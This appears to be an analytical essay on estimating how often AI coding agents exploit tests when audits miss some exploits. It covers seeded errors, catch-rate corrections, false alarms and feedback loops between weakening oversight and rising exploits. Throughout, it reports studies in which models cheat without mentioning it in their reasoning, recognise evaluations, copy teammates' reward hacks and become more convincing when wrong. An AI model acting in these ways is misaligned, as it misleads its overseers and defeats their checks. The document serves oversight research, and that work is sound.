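Other developers have made this kind of mistake. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic over three incidents. Exploits can also go unmentioned without a training accident. AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating in the chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, rarely wrote any for the specific action that counted as cheating. Asking models afterwards didn't solve the problem, since they described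 their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Google noticed the change because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions. A developer can do this routinely by keeping two exploit counts, one from a monitor that reads the reasoning and another from a check that sees only the code and the actions. If the count from the reasoning falls and the count from the code doesn't, the model has probably become harder to read. The second count is useful only if training doesn't target it too. The AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the most informative and fragile monitoring channels out of training entirely. According to Google's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company similarly avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal.

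### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues call this evaluation gaming and consider it a growing threat to audits. Mowshowitz writes that Gemini 4 Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which the model predicted that hijacking a compiler would make it "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper" and told itself not to do it. A model that refrains for that reason might act differently if it did not expect to be observed.

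A model's results don't always look better when it recognizes that it is being tested. According to Forkast, when Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform, the model tried to work out what the test was for. In about 70% of those samples, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy didn't suit the test. A measured exploit rate could therefore be too high or too low.

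Comparing test and live rates across versions can reveal when a falling test rate doesn't reflect an improvement in live work. Suppose one version exploits 8% of the planted opportunities in a test set and 4% of those that auditors identify in live work. That gap alone means little, because the planted opportunities may be more tempting. The next version exploits 2% in the test and still 4% in live work. A developer that relied on the test alone would report a large improvement, although users are no better off.

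Test recognition is only one explanation for such a split. Engineers may have trained the model on scenarios much like those in the test, or the live work may have shifted towards tasks with more tempting shortcuts. To help distinguish these explanations, the developer can write some new test items in the style of the old test and build others from real work sessions, with the same kinds of shortcut in both. A model that has merely memorised the old scenarios should cheat more on both new sets than it did on the old test, while one that recognises tests should cheat more only on the items that look like real work.

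The most realistic version places the planted opportunities in the agents' ordinary queue, among real requests, with the usual tools and permissions. The precautions for seeded errors also apply to these tasks.

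## Correcting the exploit count for the checking behind it

A developer that knows both the detected exploit frequency and the catch rate can estimate the true exploit rate and the number of exploits that have entered use.

### Dividing by the catch rate

If auditors choose items at random, the items they examine contain about the same share of exploits as all the work does. The auditors find only some of these exploits, so

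detected exploit frequency = true exploit rate × catch rate

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

corrected exploit rate = detected exploit frequency ÷ catch rate

The exploit count and the catch rate have to come from the same audits. A catch rate from everyday code review can't correct a count from specialists who rerun every test, because the specialists probably catch a larger share of exploits.

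Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 work items in the first quarter and 40,000 in the fourth. The company doubles the number of audits, but the auditors have less time for each one, and the share of seeded errors they catch drops from 60% to 20%.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Work items | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Items audited | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Exploits found | 24 | 32 |
| Detected exploit frequency | 1.2% | 0.8% |
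| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Corrected exploit rate | 2% | 4% |
| Estimated exploits in all items | 200 | 1,600 |
| Escaped exploits | 176 | 1,568 |

The detected frequency falls by a third, while the corrected rate doubles. The last row is the estimated total minus the exploits found, assuming the audits are the only check.

Escaped exploits rose almost ninefold. Four times as much work and twice the exploit rate account for a factor of eight, and weaker checking adds only about 11% to that. Even in the first quarter, the auditors had a 12% chance of finding a given exploit (20% coverage multiplied by a 60% catch rate). By the fourth quarter, the chance was 2%. At 12%, they would have found 192 exploits that quarter, and 1,408 would still have escaped. The weaker checking mainly deprived the company of a warning, since a jump from 24 detected exploits to 192 would have been hard to overlook.

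Data on a different kind of error shows how much the correction can matter. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. In 60 papers, the checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, it caught 60% of 90 deliberately inserted mistakes. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 mistakes, or 7.3 per paper instead of 4.4.

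### How precise the corrected rate is

The exploit count and the catch rate both come from samples, so chance affects both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty when an AI model grades answers and people check a sample of its grades. If false alarms are negligible, the formula reduces approximately to

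(relative standard error)² = (1 − detected frequency) ÷ exploits found + (1 − catch rate) ÷ seeds caught

Suppose the company plants two seeds per hundred audits. Auditors catch 24 of 40 seeds in the first quarter and 16 of 80 in the fourth. The sums are 0.041 + 0.017 for the first quarter and 0.031 + 0.050 for the fourth, and their square roots give standard errors of about 24% and 28% of the corrected rates. The 95% ranges, calculated on a logarithmic scale because the counts are small, are 1.2% to 3.2% for the first quarter and 2.3% to 7.0% for the fourth.

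These ranges overlap. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in sixteen, so the company has a reason to look closer but not proof that its models got worse. The rise in escaped exploits is much clearer, because the volume of work is known and it quadrupled. Roughly 100 to 300 exploits escaped in the first quarter, compared with 880 to 2,760 in the fourth.

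The two terms in the formula also show where extra effort would help most. In the fourth quarter, the seeds contribute more uncertainty than the audits. Planting 80 more seeds would cut the standard error from 28% to 24%, while auditing 4,000 more items would cut it only to 26%. But the extra seeds would bring the total to 160 in 4,000 audits, or four per hundred, which is enough to start changing how people search.

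The formula treats every finding as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if one agent repeats the same trick across a project. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used resampling to handle a similar problem when estimating, with an AI classifier, how often reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew whole papers at random instead of single pairs of comments and varied the classifier's error rates. A developer could resample whole projects in the same way. The resulting range would usually be wider than the formula's and would better reflect the uncertainty.

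### False alarms

So far the example has assumed that all the findings are real exploits, but auditors, like automated monitors, sometimes raise false alarms. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the positive results into two groups. For exploits, this gives

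detected frequency = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is the share of sound items that auditors correctly pass, or one minus the false alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives

corrected exploit rate = (detected frequency + specificity − 1) ÷ (catch rate + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 99.7%, auditors wrongly report three of every thousand sound items as exploits. The corrected exploit rate is then 0.009 ÷ 0.597, or about 1.5%, in the first quarter and 0.005 ÷ 0.197, or about 2.5%, in the fourth. About six of the 24 findings in the first quarter and 12 of the 32 in the fourth were false alarms. The corrected rate still rises, but by about two thirds instead of doubling, and the estimate of escaped exploits in the fourth quarter drops from 1,568 to about 995.

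This correction needs a very precise estimate of specificity. If auditors examine 1,000 sound items and raise three false alarms, their long-run false alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.06% and 0.88%. At the upper end, false alarms alone would explain the entire fourth-quarter count. Including this uncertainty in the formula from Lee and colleagues widens the 95% range for the fourth quarter to between about 0.1% and 5%, which is too wide to be much use.

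Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a health survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced that share to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, because the validation study tested only 32 people without HIV.

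Pinterest faces this problem every day when it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. If the true share is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positives false. Pinterest normally reports the measured share uncorrected, and corrects it once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. The example company would pass that threshold in both quarters. When the measured share jumps, Pinterest has experts recheck the positives that most influence it before accepting the rise.

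AI reviewers can raise far more false alarms than this. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware design code and found that they rejected 22% of correct designs.

With only 56 findings, the company can have fresh experts recheck them all, which is easier than measuring specificity to a fraction of a percent. If the experts discard nearly every false alarm, dividing the number of remaining findings by the catch rate is good enough. The experts may also discard some real exploits, so caught seeds should go through the same recheck and count as catches only if they pass it.

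The Rogan-Gladen formula can also produce impossible rates. With a specificity of 99%, the fourth quarter's rate would be about −1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. A developer that did the same without saying so might report an exploit rate of zero, even though the negative result could equally mean that its specificity figure is wrong or doesn't apply to the items it audited.

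### What it means to find nothing

An audit that finds no exploits is reassuring only if the auditors would probably have found some had there been any. If a fraction f of audits detect an exploit in the long run, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 audits with no findings, f could therefore still be about 0.3%.

Dividing by the catch rate gives the highest true exploit rate compatible with the result. If auditors catch 60% of exploits, that rate is 0.5%. If they catch 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command, it is about 2.2%, or around 880 exploits among 40,000 items. Auditors who catch 13.6% would need about 4,400 audits without a finding to rule out a rate above 0.5%, compared with 1,000 for auditors who catch 60%.

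Wildlife biologists use the same reasoning at wind farms, where searchers look for bats and birds killed by the turbines. *Evidence of Absence software* (Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that calculates the largest credible number of deaths, even when searchers find no carcasses. Biologists plant carcasses to estimate how many the searchers miss. *Efficacy and cost of acoustic-informed and wind speed-only turbine curtailment* used 42 discreetly marked bat carcasses at a wind farm in Wisconsin, and the searchers did not know when or where these would be placed. The study excluded any that scavengers had taken before the search, much as a developer leaves unreviewed seeds out of the catch rate.

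The worst case is a check that catches nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automated gate meant to stop faulty versions of it. The gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. No formula could have estimated the number of defects from the gate's output, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero.

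In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and never used the notes. A developer should therefore count a seed as caught only if it appears in the final exploit count. Otherwise, a monitor that detects every seed could have a perfect catch rate while a broken connection between the monitor and the exploit count keeps the count at zero.

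### When seeds are easier than real exploits

The correction assumes that auditors catch seeds and real exploits equally often. Wind-farm researchers could test the equivalent assumption directly. *Estimating Bat and Bird Mortality Occurring at Wind Energy Turbines* reports negligible differences in how easily searchers detected the 682 artificial mice, 363 real mice and 37 bats put out for them to find. In software, someone has to invent the stand-in for an exploit, and an invented fault may be easier to spot than a real one.

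*RTLReviewBench* compared real and artificial bugs on the same 42 hardware designs. One version of each design had a real bug written by a language model, and the other had an artificial bug made by changing a single operation. In total, the twelve reviewing models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. The real bugs may have been harder to catch because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas an artificial bug changes one visible symbol.

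How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The catch rates were 94.4% for real bugs and 98.2% for artificial ones. Using the artificial rate would make the corrected rate only about 4% too low, but would predict fewer than a third of the misses that occurred. Easy seeds therefore distort the estimate of missed exploits much more than the corrected rate, at least when reviewers are good. If reviewers catch few exploits, both estimates can be badly wrong.

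The table shows the example's corrected rates if auditors catch real exploits less often than seeds, ignoring false alarms.

| Catch rate for real exploits | Quarter 1 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for seeds | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three quarters of the seed rate | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Half the seed rate | 4.0% | 8.0% |

In every row, the fourth-quarter rate is twice the first-quarter rate. If seeds are too easy by the same proportion throughout, the trend is still right even though the rates themselves are wrong. Confirmed findings also set a minimum, because even if the auditors missed nothing, the rates would be 1.2% and 0.8%, apart from sampling error.

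A change in the seeds could create a false trend. Suppose the first quarter's seeds were easy, and auditors caught 60% of them but only 30% of real exploits. The true rate would then already have been 4% in the first quarter and would not have risen since. This could happen by accident if the company's engineers got better at writing seeds during the year. To prevent it, the company can keep a core set of seed recipes unchanged, calculate the trend from those alone, and use newer seeds to improve its estimate of the rate's level. If the core seeds still gave 60% and 20%, auditors would have to catch real exploits twice as often as seeds in the fourth quarter for the true rate not to have risen. That is unlikely, because invented faults tend to be easier to catch than real ones.

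An upgrade can break the assumption even if the seeds stay the same, because a new model may write exploits that are harder to recognise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that a developer can reuse one measurement of an AI judge's error rates for several models only if those rates are the same on each model's output. After an upgrade, the developer should therefore keep the core set and add seeds based on the new model's own exploits.

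There may be few such exploits to copy. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes a test of reward hacking by AI research agents, found that agents rarely hacked if the instructions forbade it. The hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as fabricated results. The final test had 41 records with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones. A developer in the same position can report separate catch rates for copied and invented exploits. If auditors catch a much smaller share of the copied ones, the developer should correct its count with that lower rate, even though it will be less precise.

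Seeds can also be too hard, or not be faults at all. Before *RTLReviewBench* checked the simulations that decided which designs were faulty, most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. Those misses were partly an artefact of the simulations. If a seeded exploit is actually sound code, an auditor is right to pass it, but the pass is counted as a miss, which lowers the catch rate and makes the corrected exploit rate too high. Someone should confirm that each seed does what its author intended before it enters the queue.

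### Audits aimed at suspicious items

Dividing by the catch rate also assumes that auditors choose items at random. If they focus on suspicious items, the developer has to weight each finding by one divided by the item's chance of selection, as it does when it audits high-risk tiers more heavily. An exploit found in a group where auditors examine one item in 18 then counts as 18 exploits.

Suppose that in the fourth quarter a monitor marks 4,000 of the 40,000 items as suspicious. The true rate is still 4%, but half of the 1,600 exploits are in the suspicious group. The company splits its 4,000 audits equally between the suspicious group and the rest, choosing items at random within each, and the catch rate is 20% in both.

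| | Suspicious items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Work items | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| Items audited | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Exploits found | 80 | 9 |
| Weight of each finding | 2 | 18 |
| Weighted findings | 160 | 162 |
| Divided by the catch rate | 800 | 810 |

The weighted estimate is 1,610 exploits, or 4.0%. Without weights, 89 findings in 4,000 audits would give a detected frequency of 2.2% and a corrected rate of 11%, nearly three times the true rate.

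Auditors may also search harder when they know a monitor has marked an item. Each group therefore needs its own seeds, and the company should divide each group's findings by that group's catch rate before adding the results together. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues similarly measure their labelling system's error rates on a sample chosen the same way as the main one.

Focusing audits on suspicious items helps only up to a point. In the table, the nine findings among ordinary items contribute as much to the estimate as the 80 among suspicious ones, so finding three more by chance would add 270 exploits. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which each item's risk score influenced its chance of selection. Moderate use of the scores narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Very aggressive use made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate use did, because a few items that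 were unlikely to be selected dominated the estimate. This happened even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations.

Every item also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for violations among ordinary items if auditors never check any of them. With that condition met, the estimate can be accurate on average even if the risk scores are poor. In another simulation, the scores became much worse at separating violations from other content, and the margin of error grew by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

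### Checking the estimate with two reviewers

Besides using seeds, a developer can estimate how many exploits people miss by having two reviewers examine the same items without seeing each other's findings, then comparing their lists. If the second reviewer finds most of what the first one found, the two have probably found most of the exploits, but if their lists hardly overlap, many probably remain.

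This is capture-recapture, the arithmetic from wildlife surveys that Mills had in mind for seeded errors, with one reviewer's findings in place of marked animals. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, give the basic formula:

estimated total = first reviewer's findings × second reviewer's findings ÷ findings in common

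The planted commands from Anthropic's experiment can test the formula because their true number is known. The testers caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and 137 were on both lists. The formula gives 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, compared with the actual 1,053.

The estimate is only 7% below the true total, but it is much less accurate for the commands that both checks missed. The testers and the classifier together caught 943, so an estimate of 978 implies that 35 got past both. The real number was 110, more than three times as many.

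The shortfall arises because the formula applies the classifier's block rate among the testers' catches to all the commands. The classifier blocked 137 of those 143 catches, or 96%, but only 89% of all the commands. The two checks tended to miss the same commands, which made the overlap between their catches too large and the estimate too low.

With two reviewers and no seeds, a developer could not detect this problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which used the method to look for workplace deaths missing from Norwegian registers, quotes earlier work stating that neither independence nor equal chances of capture can be tested directly. Seeds can test both because the developer knows how many there are. The developer can first run the calculation on the seeds, see how far it falls short of the true number, and raise the estimate for real exploits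 by the same proportion. For the planted commands, the increase would be about 8% (1,053 ÷ 978). This adjustment works for real exploits only if reviewers overlap on them as much as they do on seeds.

More reviewers also make the estimate more accurate. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, and compared the estimates with each document's known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For larger teams, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

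Even a large team of reviewers can all miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An agent that leaves out an inconvenient test creates a similar fault, because there is no visible mistake for reviewers to notice. If no reviewer ever finds that kind of exploit, the overlap between reviewers' findings contains no information about it.

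The method also becomes unstable when catch rates are low. Suppose two auditors in the example's first quarter examine the same 1,000 items, which contain 20 exploits. At a 60% catch rate, each finds about 12, with around seven in common, and the formula gives an estimate of 21 exploits. In the fourth quarter, 1,000 items contain 40 exploits, and at a 20% catch rate each auditor finds about eight, with an average of 1.6 in common. The estimate is 64 with one shared finding and 32 with two, and with none the formula gives no estimate. Capture-recapture can't replace seeds here, because it is too unstable in the quarter when the company most needs it.

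When there are enough findings, the overlap can show whether the seeds are realistic. In the first quarter, the second auditor found seven of the first auditor's 12 exploits, or 58%, close to the 60% catch rate on seeds. If the second auditor had found only three of the 12, or 25%, that would be a strong sign that the seeds were too easy, because shared habits usually inflate the overlap. A figure near 60% is weaker evidence that the seeds are realistic, since both auditors may have found the same easy exploits and missed the same hard ones.

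## Telling coupled drift from justified trust and from chance

Over the example company's invented year, the share of seeded errors its auditors caught fell from 60% to 20%, while its corrected exploit rate rose from 2% to 4%. The right response depends on the cause, which these figures don't show. If people checked less because models had improved, the company might not need to do anything. If a surge in work both overwhelmed the reviewers and produced more exploits, it would need more reviewers or less work. If weaker checking was itself producing exploits, the problem would keep growing even after the workload settled.

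### What each explanation predicts

Models sometimes come to exploit less without anyone aiming for it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents whose supporting software was automatically rewritten many times, with versions selected only on a performance grade. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in selection, the share with reward hacking fell from 55% in the original agent to 39% and then 32% in later ones. The total drop is only about nine cases, just beyond what chance would usually produce. If something similar happened at a company, the corrected exploit rate would fall first and people would reduce their checking afterwards.

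The catch rate could fall too, because sensible reviewers search less when faults are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if a fault escapes. In the main example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to deal with if it escapes. If 10% of items are faulty, the best policy is to check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the faults. If 2% are faulty, the best policy is to check for about four minutes, which catches only 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of all items contain a fault that escapes. Once the fault rate is below that level, checking takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer stops checking and escapes fall along with the fault rate.

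The share of items with an escaped exploit is therefore a better guide than the catch rate. When people relax for good reason, that share should stay flat or fall, though it might rise slightly depending on how they search. If reviewers stop at the first fault they find, Lijo's escape rate rises from 0.60% to 0.84% as the fault rate drops from 30% to 2%. But the example company's escaped exploits rose from 1.8% to 3.9% of all items, and its corrected exploit rate also rose, so justified trust is a poor explanation for that year's results.

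Rising volume can weaken checking by giving each reviewer more to read. It can also raise the exploit rate if the extra work includes more tasks with weak or broken tests. If volume is causing both changes, they should be largest in the busiest teams and reverse when the workload falls, though exploits per opportunity might not change.

If changes in checking and in the exploit rate reinforce each other, they should outlast the surge that started them. A change in checking should also lead to a later change in the exploit rate, even in teams with a steady workload.

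| Explanation | Seeded catch rate | Corrected exploit rate | Escaped exploits per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improved and people relaxed | Steady, or falls after the exploit rate does | Falls | Flat or falling |
| Rising volume pushed both | Falls in the busiest teams and recovers when volume drops | Rises in the same teams at about the same time | Rise and fall with volume |
| Each side feeds the other | Keeps falling after volume steadies | Rises some time after checking weakens | Keep rising, often faster and faster |

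These explanations can combine. For example, a surge of work might start a decline that feedback then continues. The example company's volume quadrupled, so its figures fit either of the last two rows, and four quarterly totals aren't enough to tell them apart.

### How a low reported fault rate weakens checking

Coupled migration requires that fewer detected exploits lead to weaker checking. Lijo tested part of this link in October 2026, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. It received one-page briefs drafted by another model, each containing nine financial figures, and could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

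The main comparison used 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer checked all of them under two conditions. When it knew the true rate, it looked up figures in every review and no wrong figure got through. When it believed the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

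The extra errors escaped only because the reviewer model checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo's model predicts that checking will decline gradually as faults get rarer, but the AI reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing. It switched between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. A developer's catch rate could therefore collapse within a week if it relies on AI reviewers and updates the error rate in their instructions. That error rate would be wrong if it was taken directly from the detected exploit frequency. In the fourth quarter, the example company would tell its reviewers the rate was 0.8% when the corrected rate was 4%.

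Underestimating the fault rate also loses more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's main example, a reviewer who believes faults are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per item but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra escapes are counted. A reviewer who believes faults are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes.

The experiment tested one model that was following the costs in its prompt, and Lijo says the result is not direct evidence about people. A similar link is plausible for human checking because of the low-prevalence effect and because people who review agents' code may become habituated, but nobody has measured how strong the link is in code review.

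### How missed exploits lead to more exploits

The link also runs the other way, from weak checking to more exploits. One route is imitation, which needs no further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to special-case the tests and to report any task they could not complete. In most of the experiments, the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

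Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included one added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

This supports the link from missed exploits to later ones, but also shows that catching an exploit may not be enough. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would prevent this. In a code repository, the equivalent would be hiding rejected branches from other agents.

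It is less clear how far the copying spreads beyond the original task. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

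The link also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of hack in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%.

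Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare hack will spread through a chain of agents that learn from one another's code. Their propagation factor is

number of examples each agent reads × chance of copying when one of them is a hack ÷ honest success rate

A hack spreads if the factor is above one and fades if it is below. Suppose each agent reads five examples, copies the hack in 10% of attempts when one of the five is a hack, and honestly solves 80% of its tasks. The factor is about 0.6, so the hack fades. On harder tasks, where the agent honestly solves only 30%, the factor is about 1.7 and the hack spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. A reviewer who removed 40% of the hacks and no honest work would bring the factor down to one.

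Successful exploits can also weaken checking directly. Most of the AI verifiers that Hu and colleagues tested accepted more hacks when they could see that the default tests had passed, a result the hacks themselves had produced.

Both sets of experiments also lend some support to the volume explanation, because failures made agents more likely to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 rarely copied a hack at first. After failing and receiving the error report, it copied one in about 4% to 30% of cases, depending on which agent had supplied the examples. A company that gave its agents more tasks with unreliable tests could therefore see more exploits without any change in review.

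Training can also drive up the exploit rate. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied reinforcement learning with an automated check that accepts some wrong answers. They proved that hacks influence training in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so as that share grows, it can grow faster. In their test, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the check looked only at the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

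The set-up made hacking easy, since the prompts contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits and the model had already practised some hacks. More generally, Moya and colleagues proved that without audits, no analysis of the complete training record (every prompt, answer and verdict) can show whether the accepted answers are all correct or include hacks, because the record looks the same in both cases.

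Evidence from larger training runs is thinner. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula that predicted how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning, based on how common they were beforehand and how much extra reward they earned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. When satisfying the grader conflicted with satisfying users or developers, the model favoured the grader more at later stages. Training alone could therefore make exploits more common, even if human checking never changed.

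Training can also make mistakes harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on the kind of feedback people give when judging answers, then asked people to evaluate answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made wrong answers more convincing but didn't make the models right more often. When this happens, the catch rate falls even though reviewers try as hard as before.

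Seeds can help distinguish inattentive reviewers from a more convincing model. If reviewers have become careless, they should miss more of both the unchanged core seeds and the seeds copied from the newest model's exploits. If the model has become more convincing, reviewers should do worse mainly on the copied seeds.

### An illustrative model of the loop

Two equations can show when these links would produce runaway decline. They are an illustration, and nobody has fitted them to a real developer. Let p be the true exploit rate and e the detection probability, so that e × p is the share of all work items in which checking finds an exploit. Then

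dp/dt = c p (g − e)

de/dt = b (e p − d₀) − k (e − e₀)

In the first equation, exploits spread when detection is below a threshold g and decline when it is above g, at a speed set by the constant c. This matches Hu and colleagues' result for rare hacks that spread by copying. The equation may overstate the early growth of exploits through training, because in the Beam report's formula a rare behaviour grows more slowly even relative to its size.

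The second equation describes a developer that decides how much to check based on how many exploits it finds. If it finds more than the usual share d₀, it checks more, and if it finds fewer, it checks less. The constant b is the strength of that reaction. The last term pulls checking back towards a fixed standard e₀, such as a rule about minimum staffing, and k is the strength of the pull.

The two sides balance when e equals g and the exploit rate is just high enough to hold checking there. After a small disturbance, they return to that balance only if k is greater than b p. (In the matrix of derivatives at the balance point, the determinant b c g p is always positive, so stability depends on the trace, b p − k, being negative.)

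When detection slips by one percentage point, the developer finds fewer exploits, although there are just as many. It takes this as good news and cuts checking further, at a rate of b p, while the fixed standard pulls checking back at a rate of k. If b p is larger than k, a small slip grows into a large one. If k > b p, or equivalently k e₀ > b d₀, the slip shrinks. This second form of the condition means that the developer would still do some checking after a long period of finding nothing.

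Now suppose the developer uses the corrected exploit rate instead:

de/dt = b (p − p₀) − k (e − e₀)

p₀ is the exploit rate at which the overseer is satisfied with the usual amount of checking. A drop in detection no longer looks like an improvement, because the correction accounts for it. The balance is stable for any positive k.

The table shows three versions over four months. In each, the balance point is a 2% exploit rate and a 30% detection probability. All three start with a 2% exploit rate, but a backlog has just cut the detection probability to 10%, so checking finds 20 exploits per 10,000 items.

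| What guides checking | True exploit rate after four months | Detection probability | Exploits found per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits found, weak pull (k = 0.1 per month) | 5.1% | 3% | 16 |
| Exploits found, strong pull (k = 0.3) | 3.6% | 22% | 79 |
| Corrected rate, weak pull (k = 0.1) | 3.4% | 25% | 86 |

(The other settings are c = 1 per month and g = e₀ = 30%. The first two rows use b = 10 and d₀ = 0.6%. The third uses b = 3 and p₀ = 2%, which gives the same reaction to a given rise in exploits.)

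In the first row, the number of exploits found barely changes for the first two months and then drops, while the true rate more than doubles. Detection reaches zero during the sixth month and stays there, because a developer that finds nothing sees no reason to check. In the other two rows, detection is back at 30% that month.

The corrected rate loses its advantage if it arrives too late. With the settings in the third row, a delay of about seven weeks is enough to make the swings grow instead of shrink. With k at 0.3, it takes a delay of about six months. Even a large company needs a couple of months to collect enough seeds for a reasonably precise catch rate, so a developer that uses the corrected rate still needs a firm minimum of checking.

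Predictive policing has a similar problem. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that sends officers to areas where officers have previously discovered crime. They proved that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and another 11%, and the software learns only from what officers discover, it will eventually send nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Also using residents' crime reports reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Their remedy was to adjust the number of crimes discovered for where officers had been sent, much as a developer adjusts its exploit count for how well people checked.

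### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has published a much larger model of the contest between monitoring and misbehaviour. It divides AI work on building new AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee or correct. In the model, people and cooperative AI systems build monitoring tools, while uncooperative systems build ways to evade those tools. Growing automation also makes behaviour harder to observe, even without deliberate evasion.

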